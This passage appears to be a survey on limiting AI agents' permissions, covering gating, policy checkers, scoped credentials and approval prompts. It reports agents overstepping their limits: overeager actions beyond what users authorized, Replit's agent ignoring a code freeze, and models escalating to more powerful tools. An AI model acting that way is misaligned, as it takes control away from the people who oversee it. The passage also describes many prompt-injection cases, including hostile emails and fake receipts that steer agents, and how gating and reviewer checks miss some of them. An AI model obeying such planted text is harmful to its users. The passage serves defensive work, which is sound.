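People often cite two figures as evidence that excess access is normal. The first, from Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, is that cloud identities (the accounts of people and programs) use only 1% of their permissions. Microsoft (2023) added when announcing the report that some identities used none. A year later, Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) put the share at 2%, based on 209 million identities in the clouds of customers who use its permission-management product.

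Microsoft had a product to sell, and an unused permission is not always unnecessary. An account that restores backups after a disaster may go years without using its access. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Suggests Tracking Cloud Permissions in 2023 Report* (2023) relayed the advice to "right-size permissions based on past activity", which could remove such access. Still, occasional needs can hardly explain a gap as large as 98%.

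*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs that build, test or release a project's code, in 213,854 repositories. It reports that 99.8% of them had too much access. GitHub gave workflows write access by default, and the 99.8% is the share that kept that default. Only about 900 workflows had a setting that changed their permissions. Some of those that kept the default must have needed write access, so the figure is better evidence of how often workflows keep the default than of how much access they need.

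Developers have since become somewhat more likely to specify permissions. *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, by Huang and Lin, compared two versions of 18,938 workflows from popular, active repositories. The share that specified no permissions fell from 84.7% in December 2022 to 74.9% in September 2024. At that pace, most developers will rely on the default for years, which is a reason to calculate permissions automatically.

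### Risk-aware causal gating

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose a method that decides before every step which tools the agent can see. Each tool has a contract listing the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its cost and its risk level. A risky tool also requires an authorization, which is a fact such as "recipient confirmed". The method repeats four steps:

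1. Search for the chain of tools with the lowest score that leads from the current facts to the goal. The score is the number of tools plus λ times their total risk, where a low-risk tool counts 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4.
2. Select the tools on that chain that could run next.
3. Hide any medium- or high-risk tool whose authorization is missing.
4. If no tool is left, show the lowest-risk one that can supply the missing authorization. If there is none, stop and ask for a person.

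Suppose a user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget. At first the agent sees only the tools for finding and reading email, and the sending tool appears after a step confirms the recipient. If the user wants only a summary, the sending tool never appears.

Iyer and Babu tested this on RiskGate, their own benchmark of 182 tasks and 100 simulated tools. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looks useful before the agent is authorized to use it. They planted three versions of a hostile instruction in each of these 80 tasks. Their worst-case agent was a simple program that obeys any such instruction if it can see the right tool. Every attack succeeded when all tools were visible. When the agent saw only the tools needed for the next step, regardless of risk, 25% of attacks succeeded. With the full method and λ set to 2, no attacks succeeded and the agent still completed every task.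 The 25% and zero rates were the same when seven language models replaced the simple program.

The zero is nearly guaranteed by the design, since no agent can call a tool that the system withholds. The 25% also follows from the design, because 20 of the 80 tasks contain a dangerous shortcut. A low risk penalty blocks legitimate work. For example, if a shortcut uses one high-risk tool and the safe route uses four low-risk ones, setting λ to 0.5 gives the shortcut a score of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, lower than the safe route's 4. The search therefore picks the shortcut, the gate hides it because it isn't authorized, and the task can stall. On RiskGate, this setting caused half of the tasks that required authorization to fail.

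When the hostile text could forge an authorization, the attacks again succeeded 25% of the time. The method also doesn't check how the agent uses a tool once the tool is visible. In the email example, the sending tool appears after the agent has read the message, so an attacker could still try to change the content or address of the outgoing email through an instruction hidden in that message.

### PRISM

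Writing a contract for every tool takes work, and the contracts may be wrong. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, find out by experiment what a task needs, much as the hand calculation did. They define the necessity of a tool *t*, given a set *S* of other available tools, as:

`N(t) = P(success with S and t) − P(success with S but not t)`

Because the agent runs in a sandbox that resets after each attempt, they can measure both terms directly. Their example is an operations assistant with 47 tools, 21 of them high-risk, whose job is to find a failed release in the logs and file a bug report. Removing the tool that reads files from cloud storage cut the success rate from 93% to 5%, and removing the tool that creates bug reports had a similar effect. Removing the terminal made no measurable difference, because the agent read a copy of the logs in cloud storage instead. A method based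 on past activity would have kept the terminal, since the agent had used it in 31% of its runs with full access.

There are too many combinations of tools to try them all, so PRISM makes 512 trial runs per benchmark and trains a model to predict whether a task would succeed with a given set of tools. It concentrates the trials on combinations where the prediction is uncertain, where high-risk tools are available, or where few tools remain. It then groups similar tasks into roles, each with its own set of tools. Among the sets that keep success high enough, it favours those in which one compromised tool leads to few high-risk ones. When a new task arrives, a router assigns it a role based on its description. If the router's confidence is low, the agent gets only the tools that the two likeliest roles share, and a user has to approve the rest.

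Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 tasks from three public benchmarks. PRISM cut the average number of tools from 45.7 to 9.9. An attacker who controlled the worst-placed tool could reach 15.9% of the high-risk tools, compared with all of them under full access. In 486 prompt-injection cases, the share in which the agent took at least one high-risk action fell from 58.2% to 6.1%. Most of the remaining failures were in tasks that required write access.

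The prediction model was right 88.7% of the time when one or two tools were missing, but only 81.4% of the time when most were missing. The benchmarks are also simulations whose responses vary less than those of real services, and the models date from 2024. A company would need a realistic copy of its systems that it can reset hundreds of times, which is easy for a code repository but much harder for a payment network.

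### MiniScope

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) avoids trial runs by using the lists that many online services publish, which show the operations each scope allows. If scope B allows everything that scope A does, MiniScope places A below B in a hierarchy. The agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. A solver then weights each scope by the number of operations it allows and picks the set with the lowest total weight that covers every call. The user approves any new scopes, and MiniScope blocks calls outside the approved scopes.

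Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant more permissions than the task needs. Suppose one call works with either a scope of 10 operations or a different one of 12, and a second call works only with the scope of 12. Choosing separately grants both scopes, for a total of 22, but the larger one alone covers both calls. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorized in several such ways. This total is a crude measure, however. It gives reading and deleting the same weight, and it counts an operation twice if two chosen scopes both allow it, so the solver may select one broad scope over two narrow ones that overlap.

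Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, and compared the solver with language models that received the same plan and list of scopes. Proprietary models such as GPT 5 matched the solver's answer 70–83% of the time, and the two open models 20–34%. The answers that didn't match usually granted too much, but some granted too little for the plan to work. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. Zhu and colleagues also applied the solver to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to such services, and found six that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector only let ChatGPT read email, but it requested scopes that covered 50 operations, including deleting email, when scopes covering 32 operations would have been enough.

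None of these tests measured attacks. MiniScope finds the least access for a given plan, and the plan comes from an agent that may have read hostile text. In one example, an email tells the agent to delete the email after replying, and the new plan then needs full access to Gmail. The user gets a prompt to approve that access and can refuse, but has to notice that something is wrong. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests required a confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. An attack that stays within scopes the user has already approved triggers no confirmation.

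### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues start from the problem that needs change midway. Under their proposal, an agent has a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more, up to a limit that its owner sets. Borrowed permissions expire, and while the agent holds them they use up a budget that slowly refills. The agent sees the prices when it plans, so it can choose a cheaper route or return a permission early. The price per minute is:

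`price = s × Σ (h × w)`

The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier *s* is based on Meta's Rule of Two, which covers three properties of a session: untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to change or send things. It is 1.5 if the session has had one of these properties and 3 if it has had two, and the system refuses any permission that would add the third. A property still counts after its permission expires, because the agent may still have the data in its context.

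In a worked example, an agent that has read public bug reports has to fix a build in a public repository. It is charged 1.5 units a minute to read the code. Adding write access brings in a second property, which raises the rate to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or 14 with a small surcharge for the repeated request. An agent that reads for six minutes, writes for six and then returns both permissions is charged 93 units. If it borrowed both for 20 minutes at the start, it would be charged 240.

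In another example, a hostile bug report contains instructions for the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent obtains read access to eight private repositories before the budget stops it, but the system blocks the pull request that would have published the code. The ban on combining all three properties prevents the leak, while the budget only limits how much private code the agent can read. The ban would also stop a developer with a good reason to move private code into a public project, unless the owner approved an exception.

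These examples come from a short simulation whose settings Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate the idea. Nobody has yet shown that agents plan differently when they see such prices. The guarantees also hold only if every route by which the agent can act passes through the component that issues the permissions. A forgotten cloud login on the same machine would break that condition.

### Comparing the four methods

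*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes judging these methods by the attacks they prevent, the actions they wrongly deny, the burden they place on users and the delay they add. No published test compares the four methods on the same tasks, so the figures below are not directly comparable.

| Method | Attacks or errors prevented | Tasks wrongly blocked | What it must know in advance |
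|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-aware causal gating | Successful attacks fell from 100% with all tools visible to 0% | None at λ = 2, half of those requiring authorization at λ = 0.5 | Each tool's requirements, effects and risk, and which sources can authorize it |
| PRISM | Cases with a high-risk action under attack fell from 58.2% to 6.1% | Overall success fell by 1.2 percentage points | Typical tasks, which tools are high-risk, and a copy of the environment that resets |
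| MiniScope | Attacks not measured; avoids the excess in permissions that language models choose | Not measured | Which operations each scope allows, and the agent's plan |
| Elastic least privilege | Not measured | Not measured | Baseline, limits, prices, and which tools carry each risky property |

PRISM has the strongest evidence because its tests used other people's benchmarks and measured both attacks and lost work. MiniScope is probably the easiest to adopt for services that publish their scopes. A shell doesn't publish scopes, so MiniScope would not have solved the bug-fixing example.

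### Does an agent with minimal access still do its job?

Cutting agents' access to the minimum could make them less useful by limiting their ability to improvise. In Luo and colleagues' tests, agents completed 79.4% of tasks with full access and 78.2% under PRISM. The difference of about four tasks in 325 was not statistically significant, although a small real loss is still possible.

Cruder ways of cutting permissions lowered task success much more. On the same tasks, two methods that inferred permissions from past use had success rates of 64.2% and 67.8%. They removed essential tools that were rarely used and kept risky ones that the agent used often. Disabling tools simply because they were risky gave a success rate of 70.9%. The objection applies to these methods, but not to cutting access according to measured need, at least on tasks like those in the tests.

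Unfamiliar tasks are harder to defend. PRISM's router had low confidence in 6.8% of sessions and prompted a user to approve more access, so limiting permissions sometimes causes an interruption instead of a failure. Luo and colleagues expect both interruptions and failures to increase when new kinds of task arrive and nobody has updated the roles. If the bug is in the project's cloud settings, the bug-fixing agent must stop and ask for the credentials it lost. The developer can then grant access to those settings alone, which is far less than the old login allowed.

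## Limiting tool calls and credentials, and withdrawing them after use

After removing the tools and permissions that the task doesn't need, the developer still has to narrow those that remain. The bug-fixing agent needs write access, but the code-hosting account that the developer connected might cover thirty repositories, while the fix changes one branch of one of them.

The mailbox is a convenient example. Suppose the developer wants a colleague to know when the fix is ready. The options, roughly from strongest to weakest, are:

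1. Remove the tool. The code-hosting service probably notifies reviewers of a new pull request anyway.
2. Replace it with a narrower one. A "notify reviewer" tool with a fixed recipient and a fixed text leaves the agent to choose only when to use it.
3. Make it read-only. The agent can look up who usually reviews this code, but it can't send anything.
4. Restrict its arguments, the inputs that the agent fills in. The agent can send email, but only to addresses inside the company.
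5. Restrict what it returns. A search of the mailbox gives senders and subject lines without the messages, while sending stays unrestricted.

Removing a tool prevents any misuse of it, while the options further down depend more on somebody having written the right rule. The order is only rough, because a read-only mailbox still lets an agent read private messages and any instructions that strangers have sent, so a tool that can only write to colleagues may be safer. The fixes to Anthropic's Git server used two of these options, removing one tool and restricting which files another would accept.

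### Five levels of restriction

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes five levels at which least privilege can apply. The last column gives example rules for the bug fix.

| Level | What it limits | Rule for the bug-fixing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which tools the agent sees | No email, publishing or cloud tools |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | Open a pull request only after the tests have passed |
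| Argument | The object, recipient, path or amount in a call | Push only to branches of this repository whose names start with `fix/` |
| Data | How much of a tool's output reaches the model | Strip keys and customer details from test logs |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A sub-agent that searches the code can read it but not change it |

Restricting only the tool inventory blocks attacks that need a hidden tool, as in the tests by Iyer and Babu, but every remaining tool can still do everything it could before. Restrictions at the data level mainly make secrets less likely to leak through a tool's results, according to *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026).

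Many developers may fail to limit both the data their agents can access and the tools they can call. Of the 35 interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), nine limited both.

### Progent: checking each call against a policy

A developer could write all five rules into the agent's prompt, but then they would have the same weakness as the freeze that Replit's agent ignored. The alternative is a program between the agent and its tools that checks each call. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built such a program, in which every rule has this form:

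`effect tool when { conditions on the arguments }, fallback action`

The effect is either "allow" or "forbid". The conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern. The fallback applies when the program blocks a call, and it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent tries something else. Two rules for the bug fix might be:

`allow create_pull_request when { repo == "shop" }, fallback return message`

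`forbid create_pull_request when { base match "release/.*" }, fallback request user inspection`

When the agent calls a tool, Progent checks that tool's "forbid" rules first. If none of them matches, it checks the "allow" rules, and if none of those matches either, it blocks the call. Progent therefore sends a pull request against a release branch of the shop project to the user for a decision, and it blocks a pull request to any other repository because no rule allows it. The check doesn't use a language model, so hostile text can't change how Progent applies the rules.

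A language model writes the rules, however. It drafts the first policy from the user's request before the agent has read anything from outside, then proposes changes as the agent gets new information. In the running example from *Progent*, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name.

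Progent treats these two changes differently. A solver, a program that can prove statements about every possible input, compares the old policy with the new one. The new policy takes effect at once unless it allows a call that the old one blocked, in which case it needs approval. Later in the example, one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The instruction may fool the model into proposing a rule that allows this, but the solver will classify the proposal as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

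Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on two public benchmarks that plant hostile instructions in what the agent reads. On AgentDojo, which simulates banking, Slack, travel and office work, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% without a policy to 1.0% with one. On ASB, which covers ten other kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with a policy as without one.

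In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone cut the attack success rate to 2.5%, and the rate fell to zero when a careful person reviewed that policy and each expansion. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer had little to check. Most of the failures on ASB involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules the researchers wrote by hand stopped those attacks too.

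*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, and that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to loosen them. The solver only partly addresses the second problem, because it detects when a policy is loosened but cannot determine whether the task justifies the change. It also cannot detect whether the initial policy was too broad.

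Other attacks need no forbidden call. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a particular hotel, because booking a hotel was the task. Progent also checks only a call's arguments, not what the called program then does. If the bug-fixing agent may edit and run the tests, a rule that allows only the test command still lets it run any code, so a sandbox is needed to contain that code.

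Progent can check tool calls from a proxy between the agent and its tool servers, which requires no changes to the agent. The proxy can't check calls to built-in tools that don't go through a tool server, which in many coding products would include the shell. Covering those takes a few lines of code inside the agent.

### AgenTRIM: filtering tools at each step

Progent needs conditions on the arguments of each tool, while *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) needs only a risk label for each tool. Before deployment, AgenTRIM reads the agent's code to find its tools, runs each one to confirm what it does, and labels it low-risk or high-risk. By default, tools that only read are low-risk and tools that change something are high-risk.

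At each step the agent proposes some calls, and AgenTRIM decides which tools to make available:

- If every proposed tool is low-risk, the agent gets all the low-risk tools.
- If every proposed tool is high-risk, the agent gets only the ones it proposed.
- If the proposal is mixed, the agent gets the low-risk tools and has to propose the others again later.

The filter alone would not stop an injected payment, because a hijacked agent can propose the payment tool. A second component, a language model, judges each high-risk call and can refuse it. This judge sees a short summary of the task's progress but none of the agent's reasoning, which protects it from being persuaded by the agent. However, the summary draws on the outputs of earlier tools, so hostile text might still reach the judge.

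On AgentDojo, AgenTRIM cut successful attacks from 24.3% to 2.3%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 71.1% to 77.1%. Tasks took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much. These figures don't show whether AgenTRIM is better than Progent, because the two test set-ups must have differed. Both used GPT-4o on the same benchmark, yet attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded 24.3% of the time in AgenTRIM's tests and 39.9% in Progent's.

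Most of the remaining failures came from a single attack, an instruction to visit a web address. The tool for visiting pages counted as low-risk because it only reads them, so the judge never checked the call. The attack appeared in 21 Slack tasks and worked about half the time. In the roughly 600 other cases, only three to five attacks succeeded per run. A web address can carry stolen data in its text, so "read-only" is a poor guide to risk for any tool that contacts the outside world. Labelling every tool high-risk made the agent complete far fewer tasks, so it is not a good remedy.

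### PAuth: deriving limits from the wording of the task

Services usually rely on OAuth, the common standard for letting one program act on a user's account elsewhere. An OAuth scope can allow transfers in general, but it doesn't specify a particular transfer, such as $100 to Bob. Finer scopes would not help much, since the right amount may depend on something the agent has yet to look up. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, a system in which each service works out from the user's request exactly which call to expect.

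Suppose a user asks an agent to check the balance on a Citi credit card and, if it is over $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from a Chase account.

1. The user signs the text of the task, and both banks' servers receive it.
2. A language model at each server translates the text into a short program in a restricted form. Ordinary code then reduces the program to the call which that server should expect. For Chase, this is a transfer to the Citi account of a quarter of whatever balance Citi reports, provided the balance is over $1,000.
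3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature, so the agent can't alter the figure unnoticed.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300. Chase's server checks the signature, the condition and the arithmetic, and makes the payment. If the agent had asked for $301, or named another recipient, the server would have asked the user first.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and referred them to the user. It let all 100 tasks through without asking the user anything when the wording was complete, but only 71 with the original wording. The other 29 left a detail unspecified, such as which channels a new colleague should join.

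The agent can fill such gaps itself, which can let a manipulated task widen the limits. If the user asks it to email "the third address in my contacts file", the agent may look up the address, put it into the task and show the user the new version to sign. If an attacker has tampered with the file and the user signs, the task authorizes an email to the attacker, and every server will enforce the task as signed. PAuth assumes users review each task carefully before they submit it. All 634 test calls departed from a correct task, so they don't measure what happens when the task itself is wrong.

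PAuth also can't predict text that a language model will write, so it refers any such value to the user. This would presumably include the bug-fixing agent's patch, which nobody can derive from a request to fix a bug. Every service involved can read the user's whole request, and must either adopt PAuth or trust a proxy to run it.

### Scoped and short-lived credentials

A policy checker covers only the calls that pass through it, so credentials need limits of their own.

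The weakest common type of credential is the static key, a long password for programs. The service can't tell whether the agent or a thief is using it. OAuth tokens grant narrower access and normally expire. Some tokens work only if the holder proves it also has a second secret. A copied token is then useless on its own, but this doesn't help if someone has hijacked the agent that holds both. Other credentials identify the calling program but not whom it is acting for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* concludes that none of these types is sufficient alone and recommends combining them.

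For the bug fix, the developer could replace the connected account with a token that expires after an hour and allows pushing changes and opening pull requests in one repository. Someone who stole it could submit bad changes to that repository until the token expired, whereas the developer's full login would give them access to all thirty repositories for as long as it remained valid.

Just-in-time credentials go further, because the system issues each one only when an action needs it. *Task-Based Authorization*, part of the documentation for the open-source authorization system OpenFGA, describes agents that start with no permissions. An agent receives the right to create a ticket in project X, rather than the right to create tickets in every project. The agent still needs a starting credential to request others, and that credential could easily become a master key. To avoid this, the starting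 credential should prove only which program is asking. The system then grants the authority to act separately, after checking the user, the policy and the requested call.

According to *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, these arrangements require extra systems for managing tokens, complicate workflows when scopes are narrow, and reduce what agents can do unaided. A user tired of frequent approval requests may also grant broad approval just to stop them.

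Each agent should also have its own identity. If five agents share the developer's login, the service's log shows only the developer, and cutting off one agent cuts off the others and the developer too. With separate identities, each agent can have a record listing who owns it, which tools it may use and when its access ends. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests keeping this record after the agent is retired, so that investigators can still trace what it did. The same review warns that burdensome registration drives people to run unregistered agents on borrowed keys.

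### Passing less to sub-agents

When an agent hands part of its job to a sub-agent, it should pass on only the authority that the subtask needs.

In one scenario from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One of the messages contains a payment request. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that its own job was only to read. The sub-agent has a valid credential for payments, so the payment goes through. The bank can verify who is calling, but it can't tell that the user never asked for a payment.

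Some tokens, such as macaroons, let their holder add restrictions before passing on a copy. An agent could give a sub-agent a read-only copy that works for one task and expires after ten minutes. The restrictions work only if the service that receives the token can interpret and check them. A few early proposals for agents build on this idea, but nobody has settled how to express the scope of a task in a form that machines can process and users can understand.

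Progent can apply one policy to a whole group of agents or a separate policy to each member. Shi and colleagues tested a single policy on a coordinator with six specialist sub-agents, and it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had worked without it. The test did not show how much protection separate, narrower policies would add.

A narrow grant doesn't limit what a sub-agent can bring about through its parent, which may act on hostile text in the sub-agent's report.

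### Permissions that outlive their use

An expiry time limits how long a token works, but the clock and the task rarely finish together. The token may run out halfway through, or it may still work long after the agent has finished. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, propose two measures of the access that is left lying around. For a workflow of T steps, let A(t) be the set of permissions the agent can use at step t, and P(t) the set that the step needs. Capability-Step Exposure adds up the unneeded permissions over all the steps:

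`CSE = Σ |A(t) \ P(t)|, for t = 1 to T`

Residual Privilege Debt is the number of permissions that still work after the last step:

`RPD = |A(T + 1)|`

In an example workflow, an agent reads a file, changes a setting, and then sends a status message. Each step needs one permission. The first row of the table adds permission to delete files, which the task never needs.

| Policy | Unneeded permissions at steps 1, 2 and 3 | CSE | RPD |
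|---|---|---|---|
| Full access, including deletion | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Everything the task needs, granted at the start | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Each permission granted when first needed, then kept | 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Each permission granted for one step only | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Granting permissions on demand halves the exposure compared with granting them all at the start, but it leaves the same debt. Only withdrawing permissions reduces the debt. Choosing a minimal set for the task, as in the previous section, only moves an owner from the first row to the second.

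Yu and colleagues replayed 12 simulated workflows of four to seven steps under the same four policies. Mean exposure was 117.33 with full access, 26 with everything granted at the start, 13 with permissions granted on demand and kept, and zero with the step-by-step lease. Mean debt, in the same order, was 22.33, 5.5, 5.5 and zero.

If each of T steps needs a different permission, the exposure is T(T − 1) when the agent gets every permission at the start and half that when it gets them on demand. The debt is T in both cases. An equal mix of workflows with four, five, six and seven steps therefore gives exactly the middle figures of 26, 13 and 5.5. The zero follows from the definition of the lease, which relies on knowing in advance what each step needs. The replay therefore confirms that the measures behave as intended, but it does not show how much excess access real agents have.

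A second test used an actual model, the small Qwen2 7B, in a simulated mail workflow. The agent had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. Yu and colleagues ran 24 episodes. In 12 of them, after the approved reply had gone out, the agent received a fake delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another message to an outside address. The model followed the instruction all 12 times. The message went out in all nine episodes where the agent still had permission to send. In the three with the lease, the system blocked the message because the permission had already lapsed. The agent finished its real task in all 24 episodes.

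The 24 episodes show that withdrawing a permission can stop an attack that a model falls for, but they don't provide an estimate of how often that would happen. They covered one model, one workflow and one hostile text, and the three repetitions of each condition produced identical choices, so each condition amounts to a single observation. The timing also favoured the lease, because the hostile text arrived just after the last legitimate use of the sending tool. If it had arrived in the first message, the agent would still have had permission to send, and the simulated lease checked only the name of the permission, not the recipient.

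Real work is also less orderly than these workflows, none of which needed the same permission twice. The bug-fixing agent will read the code again whenever a test fails, and may have to push another change after the reviewer comments. If its lease ended after each step, the agent would need read access renewed repeatedly, and whatever renews it would have to tell justified requests from hostile ones. Ending access when the agent opens the pull request, and issuing a new token if the reviewer wants changes, is cruder but much easier to run.

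Residual Privilege Debt is useful even without such a system, because an owner can measure it by listing the credentials that still work after a job ends. In the running example, that list includes the publishing token from an earlier release and last week's cloud login.

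## Whether users or the agent itself can be relied on to refuse excess permissions

Removing permissions takes work, so the developer in the running example may be tempted to leave the publishing token in place. The coding product can still ask the developer before each risky action, and the agent might choose not to use access it doesn't need. Both safeguards work some of the time, but in the studies so far, people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and many models switched to a more powerful tool when a weaker one returned an error.

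### How often people refuse

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running a command, changing a file or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number of prompts grew, a pattern known as approval fatigue. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

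A high approval rate is weak evidence that users are careless, because most prompts are for routine commands that a careful reviewer would also approve. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, but people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

Along with the newer figure, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people refuse a clearly dangerous request. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

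Fatigue only partly explains why users approve dangerous commands. Testers refused about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Most testers approved them even early on, so reducing the number of prompts would probably leave much of the problem unsolved.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful in their own projects. Anthropic also used the result to justify making automatic review the default. Even so, many people don't seem to want to review commands at all. Anthropic's usage data show that by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

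### Fewer prompts and automatic review

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that adding a sandbox to Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, because the agent no longer had to ask about commands that stayed inside the sandbox. The figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented or whether people read the remaining prompts more closely. Those prompts are mostly about going outside the sandbox, so a careless approval is now likely to matter more.

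Anthropic also reports that auto mode catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. In auto mode, a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether a call may go ahead. Like the judge in AgenTRIM, this model does not receive the agent's reasoning.

The 83% comes from a small sample. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes 52 actions from real sessions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. The reviewer missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

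In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't asked it to overwrite the branch's history. A stricter reviewer would have caught more. The fast first stage of the check missed only 6.6% of the same actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary tool calls. A slower second review of the flagged calls cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

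Some actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project without review, since the user can inspect the edits later. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites outside tests in which 36.8% of actions fell outside the reviewer's scope and its miss rate was as high as 81%. These results are compatible with the 89% from Anthropic's experiment, because that experiment used clearly dangerous commands and the outside tests used deliberately ambiguous requests.

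Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer, and its miss rate on artificial attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, fell from 12% to 7%. Automatic review is a clear improvement for people who would otherwise turn the prompts off. Anthropic concedes that automatic review is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually checks every action, and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

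### Rules that users write in advance

People who judge individual requests badly might do better if they decided beforehand what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, which included email, travel and purchases. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond them, for example by reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Yan compared three arrangements:

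- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people decided only the actions that an automatic reviewer referred to them, which included all seven excessive ones.
- 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of excessive actions, compared with 60% for those who decided every case and 54% for those with automatic review. After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 20.1 and 14.5 percentage points, but only the larger one remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most of the necessary actions. The rule-writers saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but they did not reliably save time overall because writing the rules also took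 time.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were prompted to make most of the decisions themselves. They approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they were asked about. Only 15 excessive actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. No task required private information, so a "never" rule for that category would not have prevented any task from being completed. Participants could not know this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask" for it, while 10 chose "never".

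The rule-writers approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40% among people who decided every case. Part of the gap may be a selection effect, because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, which left the more permissive people in the comparison. But selection can't explain the whole gap, since the rule-writers also let through more excessive actions in total. Writing a rule may make people feel protected, although the study can't establish this.

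The simulated day had no real consequences, and an action counted as "excessive" simply if the task did not call for it. For example, nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Yan also added 19 rule-writers after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

### Matching a rule to the right tools

A rule against deleting things works only if the system can identify which tools delete things. Yan built a prototype in which a language model identifies them from each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The participants' results did not depend on the model's classifications, because their 18 actions had fixed categories that Yan had checked.

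To test the prototype, three people labelled 120 tools, chosen from a collection of 538 to include ambiguous and high-stakes cases. Yan used 20 to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test it. The model identified the main kind of action for 90% of the test tools but the complete set of actions for only 69%. Missing a secondary action can matter because a tool that mainly edits a calendar may also send invitations to strangers.

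Yan then used the labels to simulate "never" rules. The prototype failed to stop 14% of the tools in a forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of those outside it. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the 14% only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. When the model classified ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs.

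Even perfect labels would describe what a tool can do, not what a particular call does. The people who labelled the tools read the same descriptions as the model, so their agreement with the model doesn't show that the descriptions are true.

### Graded options instead of yes or no

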